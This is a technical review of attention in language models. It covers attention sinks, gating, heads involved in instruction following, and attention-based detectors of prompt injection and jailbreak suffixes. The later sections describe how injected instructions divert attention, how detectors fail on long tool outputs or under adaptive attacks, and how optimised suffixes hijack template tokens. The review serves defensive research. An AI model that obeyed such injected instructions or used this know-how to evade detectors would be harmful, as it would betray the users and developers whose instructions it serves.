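Sinks may be a by-product of architecture and training. The chain of causes that Li and colleagues found starts with the causal mask and would put the sink at the first position even if sinks had no use. The training task also matters. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) trained tiny models to retrieve a value from a sequence. When the models also had to predict the next token at every position, the first token received 32% of the attention on average. When they were trained only on the final answer, it received 5%, and retrieval was about equally accurate. This fits the idea that sinks come from having to produce output at positions where little of the earlier text is useful, though the share varied between 9% and 46% across three runs of the same model.

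Results from Li and colleagues fit less well with the idea that heads need a way to do nothing. They rescaled each head's output to a standard size, so that attending to a token with a small value vector no longer made the output small. Sinks largely disappeared, and the validation loss of a 152-million-parameter model improved from 2.78 to 2.74. If doing nothing were essential, this change should have made the model worse. Larger models, with more heads to spare, might respond differently.

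### Whether sinks take attention from instructions

All weights in a head have the same denominator. When we divide one by another, the denominator cancels:

αᵢ / αⱼ = exp(sᵢ) / exp(sⱼ) = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ)

If an attention sink takes a share σ of the attention, every other token's weight is 1 − σ times what it would be without the sink. This leaves the ratio between an instruction token's weight and a content token's weight unchanged, because that ratio depends only on their two logits.

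In the email example, "Summarise", "invoice" and "regards" had logits of 2, 1 and 0, and their exponentials added up to 11.1. For a sink to take 80% of the attention, its exponential must be four times that total, or 44.4, which corresponds to a logit of 3.8. The table shows the weights with and without this sink, first with the original logits and then with the logit of "invoice" raised to 3.

| Token | Original, no sink | Original, with sink | "Invoice" raised, no sink | "Invoice" raised, with sink |
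|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | – | 80% | – | 61% |
| "Summarise" | 67% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| "invoice" | 24% | 5% | 71% | 28% |
| "regards" | 9% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

Whether or not there is a sink, "Summarise" has 2.7 times the weight of "invoice" with the original logits, and the change reverses this ratio.

A sink makes the instruction's attention weight fall more slowly when content becomes more salient or grows longer, but it doesn't change the ratio of the instruction's weight to the content's. When "invoice" becomes more salient, for example, the weight on "Summarise" falls only from 13% to 10%, because most of the extra attention comes from the sink. But the weight on "invoice" rises more than fivefold, and the instruction is outweighed to exactly the same degree as it would be without a sink.

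The sink does reduce how much the head adds to the residual stream. With 80% of the attention on a token that contributes almost nothing, the head's output from the instruction and the email is a fifth as large as it would be without the sink. Sinks could still affect the competition between the two, because the ratio argument covers only one head at a time. Suppose the heads that carry the instruction put 95% of their attention on the sink, while the heads that carry the email put 50% there. The instruction would then make up a smaller share of what the heads add together, even though the ratio of attention between instruction and email stayed the same within each head. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks vary considerably in strength between heads and layers, but they didn't sort the heads by what they carry.

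Sinks also make attention harder to measure. If the sink is the first token of a system prompt, a researcher who adds up the attention on that prompt will include the sink. In the example, the instruction would appear to receive 93% of the attention, although its only meaningful word receives 13%. Leaving out the first token may not be enough, because in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or line break is also a sink, and it could easily fall inside the instruction.

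### Designs that remove sinks

The usual reasons for removing sinks are numerical and have little to do with instructions. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can represent, which produced infinite values. Extreme activations also make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely.

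**A learned sink logit.** This design adds a term to the softmax denominator that belongs to no token:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ))

The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use this form, and each head learns its own value of b. If b is 3.8 in the email example, "Summarise", "invoice" and "regards" again get 13%, 5% and 2%, and the other 80% isn't assigned to any token. This affects the competition between instruction and content in the same way as a sink token whose value vector is zero.

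Xiao and colleagues tested a version with b fixed at 0, which adds 1 to the denominator. Their small model still needed several initial tokens to reach its best perplexity, while a model trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text needed only that token. Even learned logits may not completely replace the first token. In GPT-OSS, Yang and Song's edits raised attention to the first token in later layers more than random edits of the same size did.

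**Gated attention.** Here softmax stays as it is, and a gate scales the head's output afterwards:

output = g × Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

A gate multiplies a head's output by g, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the position doing the attending. If g is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing wherever its attention goes. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares about 30 variants, mostly in models with 15 billion parameters. The most effective variant has a separate g for every component of a head's output.

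| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate value for each component | 4.8% | 94 |
| One value per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| Same values for all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Applied to value vectors before averaging | 29.7% | 125 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The gate removes the sink only if it can nearly close, differs between heads and depends on the attending position. Such a gate lets a head do nothing at some positions and not others, so the table is some of the best evidence that sinks exist to give heads a way to do nothing. In the same table, a gate on the value vectors removed most of the massive activations, but the sink remained, with 30% of the attention still on the first token.

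Without the sink, other tokens receive about 1.8 times as much attention on average, but their influence doesn't grow by the same factor because the gate's average value was only 0.12. A gate with one value per head multiplies the instruction's and the content's contributions by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. A gate with a separate value for each component could change that ratio if instructions and content mostly occupy different components. Some of the gates that limit attention to untrusted tokens also give the withheld attention a separate sink channel.

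Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function without normalisation, which converts each logit to a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2%, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Sinks came back when they divided the sigmoid weights by their total. This is strong evidence that sinks depend on weights having to add up to a fixed amount.

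Removing that requirement also removes direct competition for attention. In the email example, "Summarise" would have a weight of 0.88 however long the email was. But the content's contributions still add up, so a long document can outweigh the instruction in the sum. "Invoice" and "regards" have a combined weight of 1.23, and ten more words with a logit of 0 would raise the content's total to 6.23. Li and colleagues point out that the size of this sum grows with the length of the text, which can make training unstable. Their sigmoid model also learned more slowly than the softmax one.

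### Long contexts and instruction following

If sinks wasted attention that models needed, removing them should help most with long texts. Qiu and colleagues tested this on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks. After training on sequences of 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 at that length and the ungated model 79.5. They then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how the models encode position, without further training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7.

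Most of that difference seems to come from the extension itself. At 32,000 tokens, the two models had scored nearly the same before the extension. Afterward, the ungated model's score dropped to 37.9, while the gated model still scored 72.9. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relied on its sink to regulate attention, and that the sink couldn't adapt to the new position encoding. The similar scores before the extension are evidence against the idea that sinks had been depriving useful tokens of attention.

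Newer models have much longer contexts. Kimi K3, for example, has a window of one million tokens and combines gated attention with layers that don't use softmax. Rizwan and colleagues note that its technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. Their own models were too small to establish whether gating reduces sinks. Adding a gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 32% to 26%, well within the variation between runs. The average gate value was 0.69, so the gates had not learned to close.

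Qiu and colleagues tested language prediction, knowledge, mathematics, coding and retrieval, and the other work on removing sinks mostly reports losses, activations and attention patterns. None of this work measures whether a model follows its instructions, so the effect of these designs on instruction following and prompt injection is unknown.

Two findings provide indirect evidence. Gu and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found sinks in about 99% of heads in both versions of LLaMA3-8B, so models can evidently learn to follow instructions without weakening their sinks. In the tests by Ye and colleagues described earlier, gpt-oss-20b, which has learned sink logits, was the only model that ordinary injections often fooled. It differs from the other models in too many ways to attribute this to the sink logits, but they clearly weren't enough to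 protect it.

A direct test would give a gated and an ungated model the same instruction training, then compare how often prompt injections succeed and how well each model follows a system prompt as documents grow longer. By the ratio argument, the two models should differ little unless training with gates also changes the relative logits of instructions and content, or the gates close at different rates in heads that carry instructions and heads that carry content.

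## Attention heads that carry instructions

Sinks and gates can weaken an instruction relative to content if different heads carry the instruction and the content. Some heads matter much more than others when a model follows a particular instruction. But researchers have not found an "instruction head" in the full sense, meaning one that carries instructions of every kind and does little else.

### How researchers establish a head's role

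The easiest way to look for heads that carry instructions is to see where their attention goes. A head at the end of the email prompt that gives most of its weight to "Summarise" could be carrying the instruction, but the value vector it collects may be tiny, as with an attention sink, or later layers may not use it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review early studies in which very different attention patterns produced the same predictions. In tests of jailbreaks, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that harmful text wrapped around a request drew equal attention whether or not the model complied.

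Inspecting attention patterns can also miss important heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of models' tendency to flatter and agree with users, found an influential head that none of its six observational measures had flagged. Observation is still enough for some purposes, such as building a detector from heads whose attention shifts from the original instruction to an injected one, because a detector needs only a reliable correlation.

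*Ablation* removes a head's output to see what changes. If the summaries then exceed two sentences, the model needed that head for those prompts, given its other heads. The result depends on what replaces the output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output into its average over many prompts and a part specific to the current prompt. Setting the output to zero removes both parts. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with the average, which removes only the specific part. If later layers rely on the average as a constant, as they do with massive activations, zeroing a head can damage the model even when the head is unrelated to the instruction.

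Ablation can also miss a head that carries the instruction. Suppose two heads each bring the two-sentence limit to the end of the prompt. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other is enough. Kadem and Zheng also describe backup heads, which become active only when another head is missing.

*Activation patching* copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher could run the email prompt with and without the instruction, then insert one head's output from the first run into the second. If the model now writes two sentences, that output was enough to supply the limit in that setting. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that the results depend on the prompts chosen, the size of the patched component and the measure of success.

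Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found another problem with testing components one at a time. They gave OLMo-2 models an instruction, such as "state the adjective's antonym", followed by a query. They then copied the residual stream vectors at the instruction's last token, a full stop or colon, into a prompt that contained only a filler token and the query. This moved the correct answer up the model's ranking, and copying vectors from two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of copying each separately. A component tested alone can therefore look unimportant only because another component it works with is absent.

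The same result makes attention measurements harder to interpret. Because the first full stop in a text can also be an attention sink, heavy attention to the full stop that ends an instruction could mean that a head is collecting information from the whole instruction or almost no information at all.

### Causal Head Gating

Testing every combination of heads is impossible in a model with hundreds of them. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead used training to measure how much a task depends on each head. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted the gates to make the correct answers in a dataset more probable. Each gate has the same value for every prompt, unlike the gates in gated attention.

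Training should keep the gates of helpful heads open and close those of harmful ones. But the gate of a head that makes no difference could end up anywhere, and a value near 1 would make the head look useful. Nam and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(answer | prompt, gates) − λ Σ log(G / (1 − G))

G is a head's gate. They first fitted the gates with λ at zero, then fitted them twice more, starting from those values. A positive λ pushes gates open and gives G⁺, while a negative λ pushes them closed and gives G⁻. They kept λ close to zero so that it would mainly move the gates of heads that had little effect on the answers.

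| Role of head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | No change |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |

For example, a head with a G⁺ of 0.95 and a G⁻ of 0.05 gets an irrelevance score of 0.90. When Nam and colleagues removed heads in order of score, the probability of the correct answers changed as predicted in the table.

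They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each task. On syntax questions, about 26% of heads were facilitating and 63% were irrelevant, compared with 53% and 39% in mathematics. But the facilitating heads varied between runs. For syntax, 68–73% of a model's heads were facilitating in at least one run, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. The models seem to contain several sets of heads that can each do the task. Each run finds only one such set, so a head that looks irrelevant in one run may be essential in another.

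Nam and colleagues then tested whether following instructions and learning from examples depend on different heads. They used six simple word tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One version of each prompt showed ten examples, and the other gave a written instruction and a single example. In this *contrastive* test, they fitted one set of gates on five tasks to preserve performance on one version and destroy it on the other, then measured accuracy on the sixth. With singular-plural as the sixth task, the results were:

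| Gates | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Keep examples, forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Keep instructions, forget examples | 0% | 21% |

The second row shows that the model can lose its ability to follow the instruction and still learn from examples almost as well as before. The separation is much weaker in the other direction, since the gates meant to preserve instruction following removed most of that ability. Across the six held-out tasks, performance held up well on three with the gates meant to keep instructions, and on four with those meant to keep examples. The two abilities evidently share some heads, and the number depends on the task.

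The accuracies of 0% are less conclusive than they look. The training objective rewards wrong answers on the version to be forgotten, so the gates may create an imbalance between heads that causes wrong answers without removing a distinct mechanism. The instruction prompts also contained an example, which makes the contrast less clear. The instructions were short task descriptions with no competing instruction, so the test doesn't show whether any heads favour a developer's instruction over someone else's.

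### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Researchers have closely studied two kinds of head that help models learn from examples. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it, which makes the model more likely to repeat that token. If the supplier's email contains "invoice 4417", an induction head can help the model write "4417" the next time it writes "invoice".

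*Function-vector heads* carry a compact representation of the task. To construct a function vector, researchers average the outputs of selected heads over many prompts for one task and add the averages. Inserting this vector into a model can make it perform the task without any examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that for most tasks in the model GPT-J, the benefit of including more heads began to level off at about ten.

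In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each measure and found no overlap in seven of the models and 5–15% overlap in the other five. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads typically ranked as high on the function-vector measure. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

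This correlation had misled earlier researchers. Removing the top induction heads made models worse at learning from examples, which seemed to show that induction was responsible for that learning. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test but spared the top function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage. Researchers could make the same error with instructions, since heads chosen for attending to an instruction may matter because of something else they do.

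*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) further divides learning from examples into two parts. Heads that help the model recognise the task attend more to the labels in the examples, while heads that help it work out the answer attend more to the query.

Written instructions mostly involve other heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from short instructions for about 50 simple tasks. They scored each head by replacing the instruction with uninformative text, inserting the head's average output from instructed prompts, and measuring how much the correct answer's probability rose. Without an instruction, the best models' accuracy was below 20%. Adding vectors built from the top 20 heads raised it to above 50%.

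In Llama-3.2-3B, only seven of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples, and in Llama-3.1-8B only four were. The instruction heads also had lower scores, which suggests that the work is spread across more heads. But the instruction heads were still fairly useful for building function vectors from examples, more so than the example heads were for building them from instructions.

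### Where models settle conflicts between system and user

A head that carries a task description doesn't necessarily help the model decide whose instruction to follow. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads involved in that decision by comparing prompts in which the system and user instructions agreed with prompts in which they contradicted each other. It ranked heads by how much their attention changed in strength, direction and distribution across tokens. The highest-ranking heads were concentrated in layers 19–23 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 18–22 of Llama-3.1-8B.

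These changes don't show that the heads resolve the conflict, because contradictory prompts also contain different words. Wan and colleagues then trained small add-on weights only in the selected layers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B in a system of cooperating AI agents.

| Layers trained | Accuracy on medical questions | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.8% |
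| Random layers | 31.3% | 11.7% |
| Selected layers | 34.8% | 12.1% |

The selected layers clearly outperformed random layers on the medical questions, but random layers achieved nearly the same gain on the science questions. Accuracy on these questions is also only an indirect measure of whether a model obeys its system prompt.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tested obedience more directly in the same Llama model, using many conflicting constraints, such as on language and length. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, could predict from the last token of the prompt whether the reply would obey the system, the user or neither. Its performance rose sharply until about layer 10, well before the layers that Wan and colleagues identified. The attention changes that Wan and colleagues measured may therefore come after much of the decision about whom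 to obey.

Zeng also estimated how much the tokens of each constraint directly raised or lowered the score of the first word of the reply. For each token, this means multiplying the attention weight by the value vector and measuring how far the result pushes the model toward that word. Zeng counted a conflict as detected if the two constraints pushed in opposite directions, which happened in 26% of system–user prompts. The system's constraint won in only 11% of those cases. When the prompt instead attributed the constraints to a majority and a minority of people, the model detected fewer conflicts, 16%, but the majority's constraint won 72% of them. (Zeng's table describes the 11% and 72% as shares of all prompts, but 72% can't be a subset of 16%, so they must be shares of the detected conflicts.)

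So detecting a conflict did not lead this model to favour the system. However, the measure is rough because it leaves out information that reached the last position through other tokens, and it divides each contribution by the sum of the two, which reverses both signs when the sum is negative. Some wins may therefore be credited to the wrong side.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, provide stronger evidence that a model can represent the outcome of a conflict without favouring the system prompt. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as replying in JSON and replying in plain prose. The models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of conflicts. As a control, they put both constraints in the user message. Moving one to the system prompt raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B but lowered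 it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B.

A probe on that Llama model predicted which side's constraint the model would follow with 97% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Predictions based only on the type of constraint, the style of the prompts and which side had which constraint were 80% accurate, so much of the probe's success could come from recognising the kind of prompt. The remaining improvement suggests that the model represents the outcome internally before it generates any text, even though it usually follows the user's constraint.

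To test whether this representation affects behaviour, they added vectors to the residual stream at layer 12. The average of four probe directions, each trained on a different conflict, raised compliance with the system from 13% to 53% of coherent replies. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%, so high probe accuracy is a poor predictor of where an intervention will work. Zeng had less success with a vector taken from the majority–minority prompts. It seemed to strengthen instruction following without favouring the system, and its effects somewhat resembled those of a random vector.

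### How concentrated instruction following is

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about individual heads. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of several Llama models on six instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. In the main example, an instruction to write in capital letters, removing a few important heads sharply reduced compliance. But copying the tuned model's version of those heads into the base model recovered little of that compliance, while copying certain neurons in the early feedforward networks recovered much more.

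The heads are therefore necessary but far from sufficient. They attend strongly to the instruction and pass on a signal that depends on earlier neurons, and later neurons turn this signal into output. The six instructions also shared few of their most important heads. The researchers chose these six because the model's internal signal for them was strong enough to study, so other instructions may depend on components that are spread even more widely.

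A model's use of facts from its context can depend on fewer components than its instruction following does. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studied conflicts between what a prompt says and what a model learned in training. Suppressing five heads reduced the score for following the prompt by 0.83 in a Gemma base model, 0.41 in Qwen and 0.31 in Llama, while removing random heads had almost no effect. The same heads mattered after instruction tuning. If these results hold for ordinary documents, a few heads could carry much of the content, while many components contribute to following the instruction.

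But even a simple function can involve far more heads than the few most obvious ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that in Pythia-2.8B, the group associated with induction contained 443 of the 1,024 heads. In four models, the effect of removing the five strongest induction heads plus the effect of removing only the rest of their group was well over the effect of removing the whole group. The two removals caused much of the same damage, as they would if the two sets of heads worked together in a chain. Adding up the effects of individual heads can therefore overstate their combined effect, just as testing redundant heads one at a time understates it.

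Interventions on single heads are better at breaking a behaviour than at strengthening it. In the jailbreak tests, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports that halving or doubling the output of important heads, or adjusting their attention logits, had weak and inconsistent effects, while removing selected heads entirely reduced harmful compliance much more. A defence that strengthens one head, or a few heads chosen for a single instruction, is unlikely to make a model follow its developer's instructions reliably.

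Multiplying a head's output by a single number, as a gate with one value per head does, also leaves the ratio between the instruction's and the content's contributions unchanged. An intervention that favours the developer's instruction has to change how the head divides its attention between the two, or change the vectors it collects from them.

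## What happens to attention when content contains a rival instruction

Suppose the supplier's email contains a sentence telling the model to do something other than summarise. Heads that normally attend to the developer's line may attend to this sentence instead. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls this shift the *distraction effect* and uses it to detect prompt injection.

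A detector can work if a drop in attention to the developer's instruction reliably correlates with the model obeying the wrong instruction. A defence that restores this attention will work only if the drop helps cause that failure.

### Detecting an injection from a few heads

Hung and colleagues measure attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of the reply. For each head, they add up the weights on the tokens of the original instruction. In Llama3-8B, some heads gave the instruction much less attention when the data contained an injected instruction, and the injected text received more. The more often a type of attack succeeded, the less total attention the original instruction received. But the strongest type combined elements of the others, so it probably added more text, which would reduce the instruction's share anyway.

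To find the affected heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences. The instruction told the model to say a particular word. In the attacked version of each sentence, a command at the end told the model to say something else. A head counts as *important* if

clean mean − k × clean SD > attacked mean + k × attacked SD

where the means and standard deviations (SD) are those of the instruction's attention in that head, and k is 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction 60% of its attention in clean prompts, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 10% in attacked prompts, with a standard deviation of 4. The head qualifies because 60 − 20 is greater than 10 + 16. If the attacked mean were 30%, the head would fail the test even though the instruction had lost half its attention.

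In Llama3-8B, about three of the 1,024 heads qualify. A prompt's *focus score* is the average attention that these heads give the instruction, and the detector flags prompts that score below a threshold. Detection requires no extra run of the model.

Hung and colleagues report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored 0.99–1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark of short language tasks, and 0.97–0.99 on deepset, a public collection of prompts. Two detectors trained on large collections of known attacks were less consistent. One scored 0.97 and 0.75 on the two datasets, and the other 0.69 and 0.90. With Llama3-8B on deepset, Attention Tracker scored 0.99 using its selected heads and 0.82 when averaging over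 all heads.

The deepset prompts have no developer instruction, so the researchers put the same dummy instruction, to say a meaningless word, before each one. They also tried 13 other openings with a small Qwen model. "Today is Tuesday" and a string of random letters both gave an AUROC of about 0.97, although neither is an instruction. A low focus score may therefore mean only that something later in the prompt draws a lot of attention, whatever comes first, and not that the model has abandoned an instruction.

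### Why long tool outputs hide the shift

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the detector on agents. Their hardest dataset came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injections in the output of tools such as banking or messaging services. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool output as the data.

They found that Attention Tracker's published code differs from the paper. Instead of using the instruction's attention A(I) directly, the code compares it with the attention on the data, A(D):

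focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

This is probably an improvement, because it ignores attention that goes to a sink or to the chat template.

The code also had a bug. For most of the models, it put a second start token before the prompt, which shifted every later token by one position, so it summed attention at the wrong positions. Kawasaki and Lee kept the ratio and fixed the bug. Their version still averaged 0.97 on deepset, which confirms the original result for short prompts.

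On AgentDojo, the same detector scored 0.83 with Gemma 2 but only 0.39–0.59 with the other four models, which is close to guessing. With Llama3-8B, the focus scores of clean and attacked prompts largely overlapped. Kawasaki and Lee attribute the failure to the length and structure of tool outputs.

The dilution formula shows how length could have this effect. Suppose an instruction has 50 tokens and an injection has 20, both with a logit advantage of 3. In data with 100 ordinary tokens, the injection lowers the focus ratio from 91% to 67%. In data with 10,000 ordinary tokens, it lowers the ratio from 9.1% to 8.8%, a change that could easily be hidden by normal variation between tool outputs.

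Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because added text should lower the instruction's share of attention in every head. In Qwen2-1.5B, attacks lowered it in nearly all heads on deepset and on a set of emails, but on AgentDojo the share rose in 42% of heads. Attention Tracker selects only heads in which the share falls, so it discards any information the others could provide.

Kawasaki and Lee therefore built AttnDA, a linear classifier that uses all heads. Apart from a small stabilising term, each head's weight is

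weight = (attacked mean − clean mean) / (attacked variance + clean variance)

where the means and variances are those of the head's focus ratio. A head that attends more to the instruction under attack gets a positive weight, and a head with consistent behaviour counts for more than an erratic one. The table gives the average AUROC across the five models. "Synthetic" means that the detector learned from the 30 generated sentences, and "matching" means that it learned from other examples in the same dataset.

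| Dataset | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, matching | AttnDA, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool outputs) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The 0.94 on AgentDojo shows that a classifier can still use attention to detect an injection in a long tool output, but only if it was trained on similar outputs. When AttnDA was trained on one of the other three datasets, it scored 0.62–0.65 on AgentDojo. Different heads seem to matter for AgentDojo. In Qwen2-1.5B, the weights learned from AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06–0.17 with those learned from other datasets, compared with 0.80 between weights learned from two random resamplings of the AgentDojo data.

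These results are uncertain because they come from 51 AgentDojo samples. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.94 is 0.84 to 1.00, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few examples.

Methods that read attention transferred better than a classifier that reads the last layer's vectors. On datasets other than the one used for training, AttnDA averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75, while the classifier averaged 0.58. But storing all the attention weights for a 2,048-token prompt raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. A program that kept only the last token's attention weights would need less.

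### Detection under optimised attacks

Attackers may also refine their text until it works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests defences against such attacks. Running Attention Tracker on Gemini would have required too much computation, so the team used Gemma-2-9B, one of the models in the original Attention Tracker paper. The injections tried to make an email assistant send private information to the attacker.

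The tracker caught 87% of injections from one automated attack method and 69% from another, at a threshold that produced 10% false positives. A stricter threshold produced fewer false positives, but the tracker then missed many more injections from the second method. ShieldGemma, a separate classifier model, had high detection rates with no false positives.

The attack methods optimised their text against the model, but apparently not against the tracker. An *adaptive attack*, one developed against the particular defence, can succeed much more often. In the same report's tests on Gemini 2.0, one method succeeded 18% of the time against *spotlighting*, a defence that marks untrusted text. After the researchers adapted the attack to that defence, it succeeded 82% of the time. Attention Tracker's detection rates could fall similarly.

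Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested their detector, Rennervate, against adaptive attacks. Rennervate classifies each token of the data separately, so it can delete an injection and let the original task continue.

1. For each data token, Rennervate collects the attention it receives from up to the first 32 tokens of the reply, in every head.
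2. A small trained network combines these weights, giving more importance to the most informative reply tokens and heads, and estimates whether the data token belongs to an injected instruction.
3. The program averages the estimates over five neighbouring tokens to smooth out isolated mistakes.
4. It deletes the tokens that still look injected, and reports an attack if more than five of them occur in a row.

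The network learned from 100,000 labelled examples. On held-out examples with LLaMA3-8B, it classified 99.4% of texts correctly, compared with 83.2% for Attention Tracker. Deleting the suspicious tokens cut the attack success rate from 61% to 0.2%.

Rennervate's accuracy on five unfamiliar combinations of tasks ranged from 80% to 100% across the five models. In the worst case, with LLaMA3-8B, it missed 35% of the injections, and 24% of attacks still succeeded after deletion.

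Rennervate seems to be more accurate when it can use the start of the reply. With an older model called Dolly, accuracy was 81% when the detector had one reply token, 93% with two and 98% with 16. The attention pattern may become clearer once the model has begun to carry out one of the instructions. To get this benefit, an application has to hold back the reply, and any action in it, until the check is finished.

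Two automated attacks that could observe the system's output succeeded 94–100% of the time without Rennervate. With it, they succeeded 9–19% of the time on LLaMA3 and at most 2% on the other four models. Another attack had access to the internals of both LLaMA2 and the detector, and was optimised to evade detection as well as to control the reply. It succeeded 0–5% of the time.

These are good results, but the attacks that observed only the output had at most 20 or 70 tries per target, while some of Google's adaptive attacks on defended Gemini models used more than 100,000 queries.

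Deletion can also reduce performance on the task. When the task was to correct a text's grammar, an automated judge preferred replies based on the original clean text in 83–98% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss. Zhong and colleagues attribute much of this loss to the detector removing the injected command more reliably than the material that came with it, such as a pair of sentences to compare.

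### Suffixes that take over the template tokens

Stronger causal evidence comes from *jailbreak suffixes*, strings of mostly unintelligible text that a user adds to a harmful request to stop the model from refusing. This is a direct attack because the user writes both parts, but the suffix and the request still compete for influence over the start of the reply.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studies jailbreak suffixes from one widely used automated method, mainly in Gemma2-2B. The only tokens between the suffix and the reply are the template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. When the researchers blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix in every layer, nearly all of 1,000 previously successful jailbreaks failed. Blocking attention to the suffix from elsewhere, such as from the opening words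 of the reply, stopped the attack only occasionally.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that blocking the suffix's route to the template tokens stopped most of the jailbreaks even when they supplied an agreeable opening for the model's reply. This suggests that the suffix does more than make the model open with a word of agreement.

They also tested the reverse by copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attempt into a failed attempt at the same request. Across 300 such pairs, most of the failed attempts then succeeded. For these attacks, the information that attention brings to the template tokens is therefore necessary for success and usually sufficient.

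Attention weights alone don't show how much of that information comes from the suffix, so Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated a *dominance score*. If Y is the total attention output at the last template token in one layer, and Yₜ is the part that comes from a group of tokens, then

dominance = (Yₜ · Y) / (Y · Y)

The dominance score is the fraction of Y that the group supplies, measured along Y's direction, so the scores of all tokens add up to one. For example, if Y is (4, 0) and the suffix supplies (3, 1), the suffix's score is 12/16, or 75%.

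In the upper half of the layers, the optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other text in the same position, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's own contribution almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this *hijacking*. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance (rank correlation 0.55), and the trend held among failed attempts alone.

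Yet a jailbroken model still answers the request, so information about the request's subject must reach the reply by some other route. For example, later words of the reply can attend to the request directly. The suffix may keep the request from triggering a refusal while leaving the model able to process it.

The proposed mitigation finds the top 1% of attention weights from the user's text to the template tokens and reduces those contributions to a tenth of their size. This does not require knowing where a suffix begins. In test sets where about 60% of attacks normally succeeded, the success rate fell to 9% in Gemma2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1. Scores on MMLU fell by one point or less, and scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell by about two points or less.

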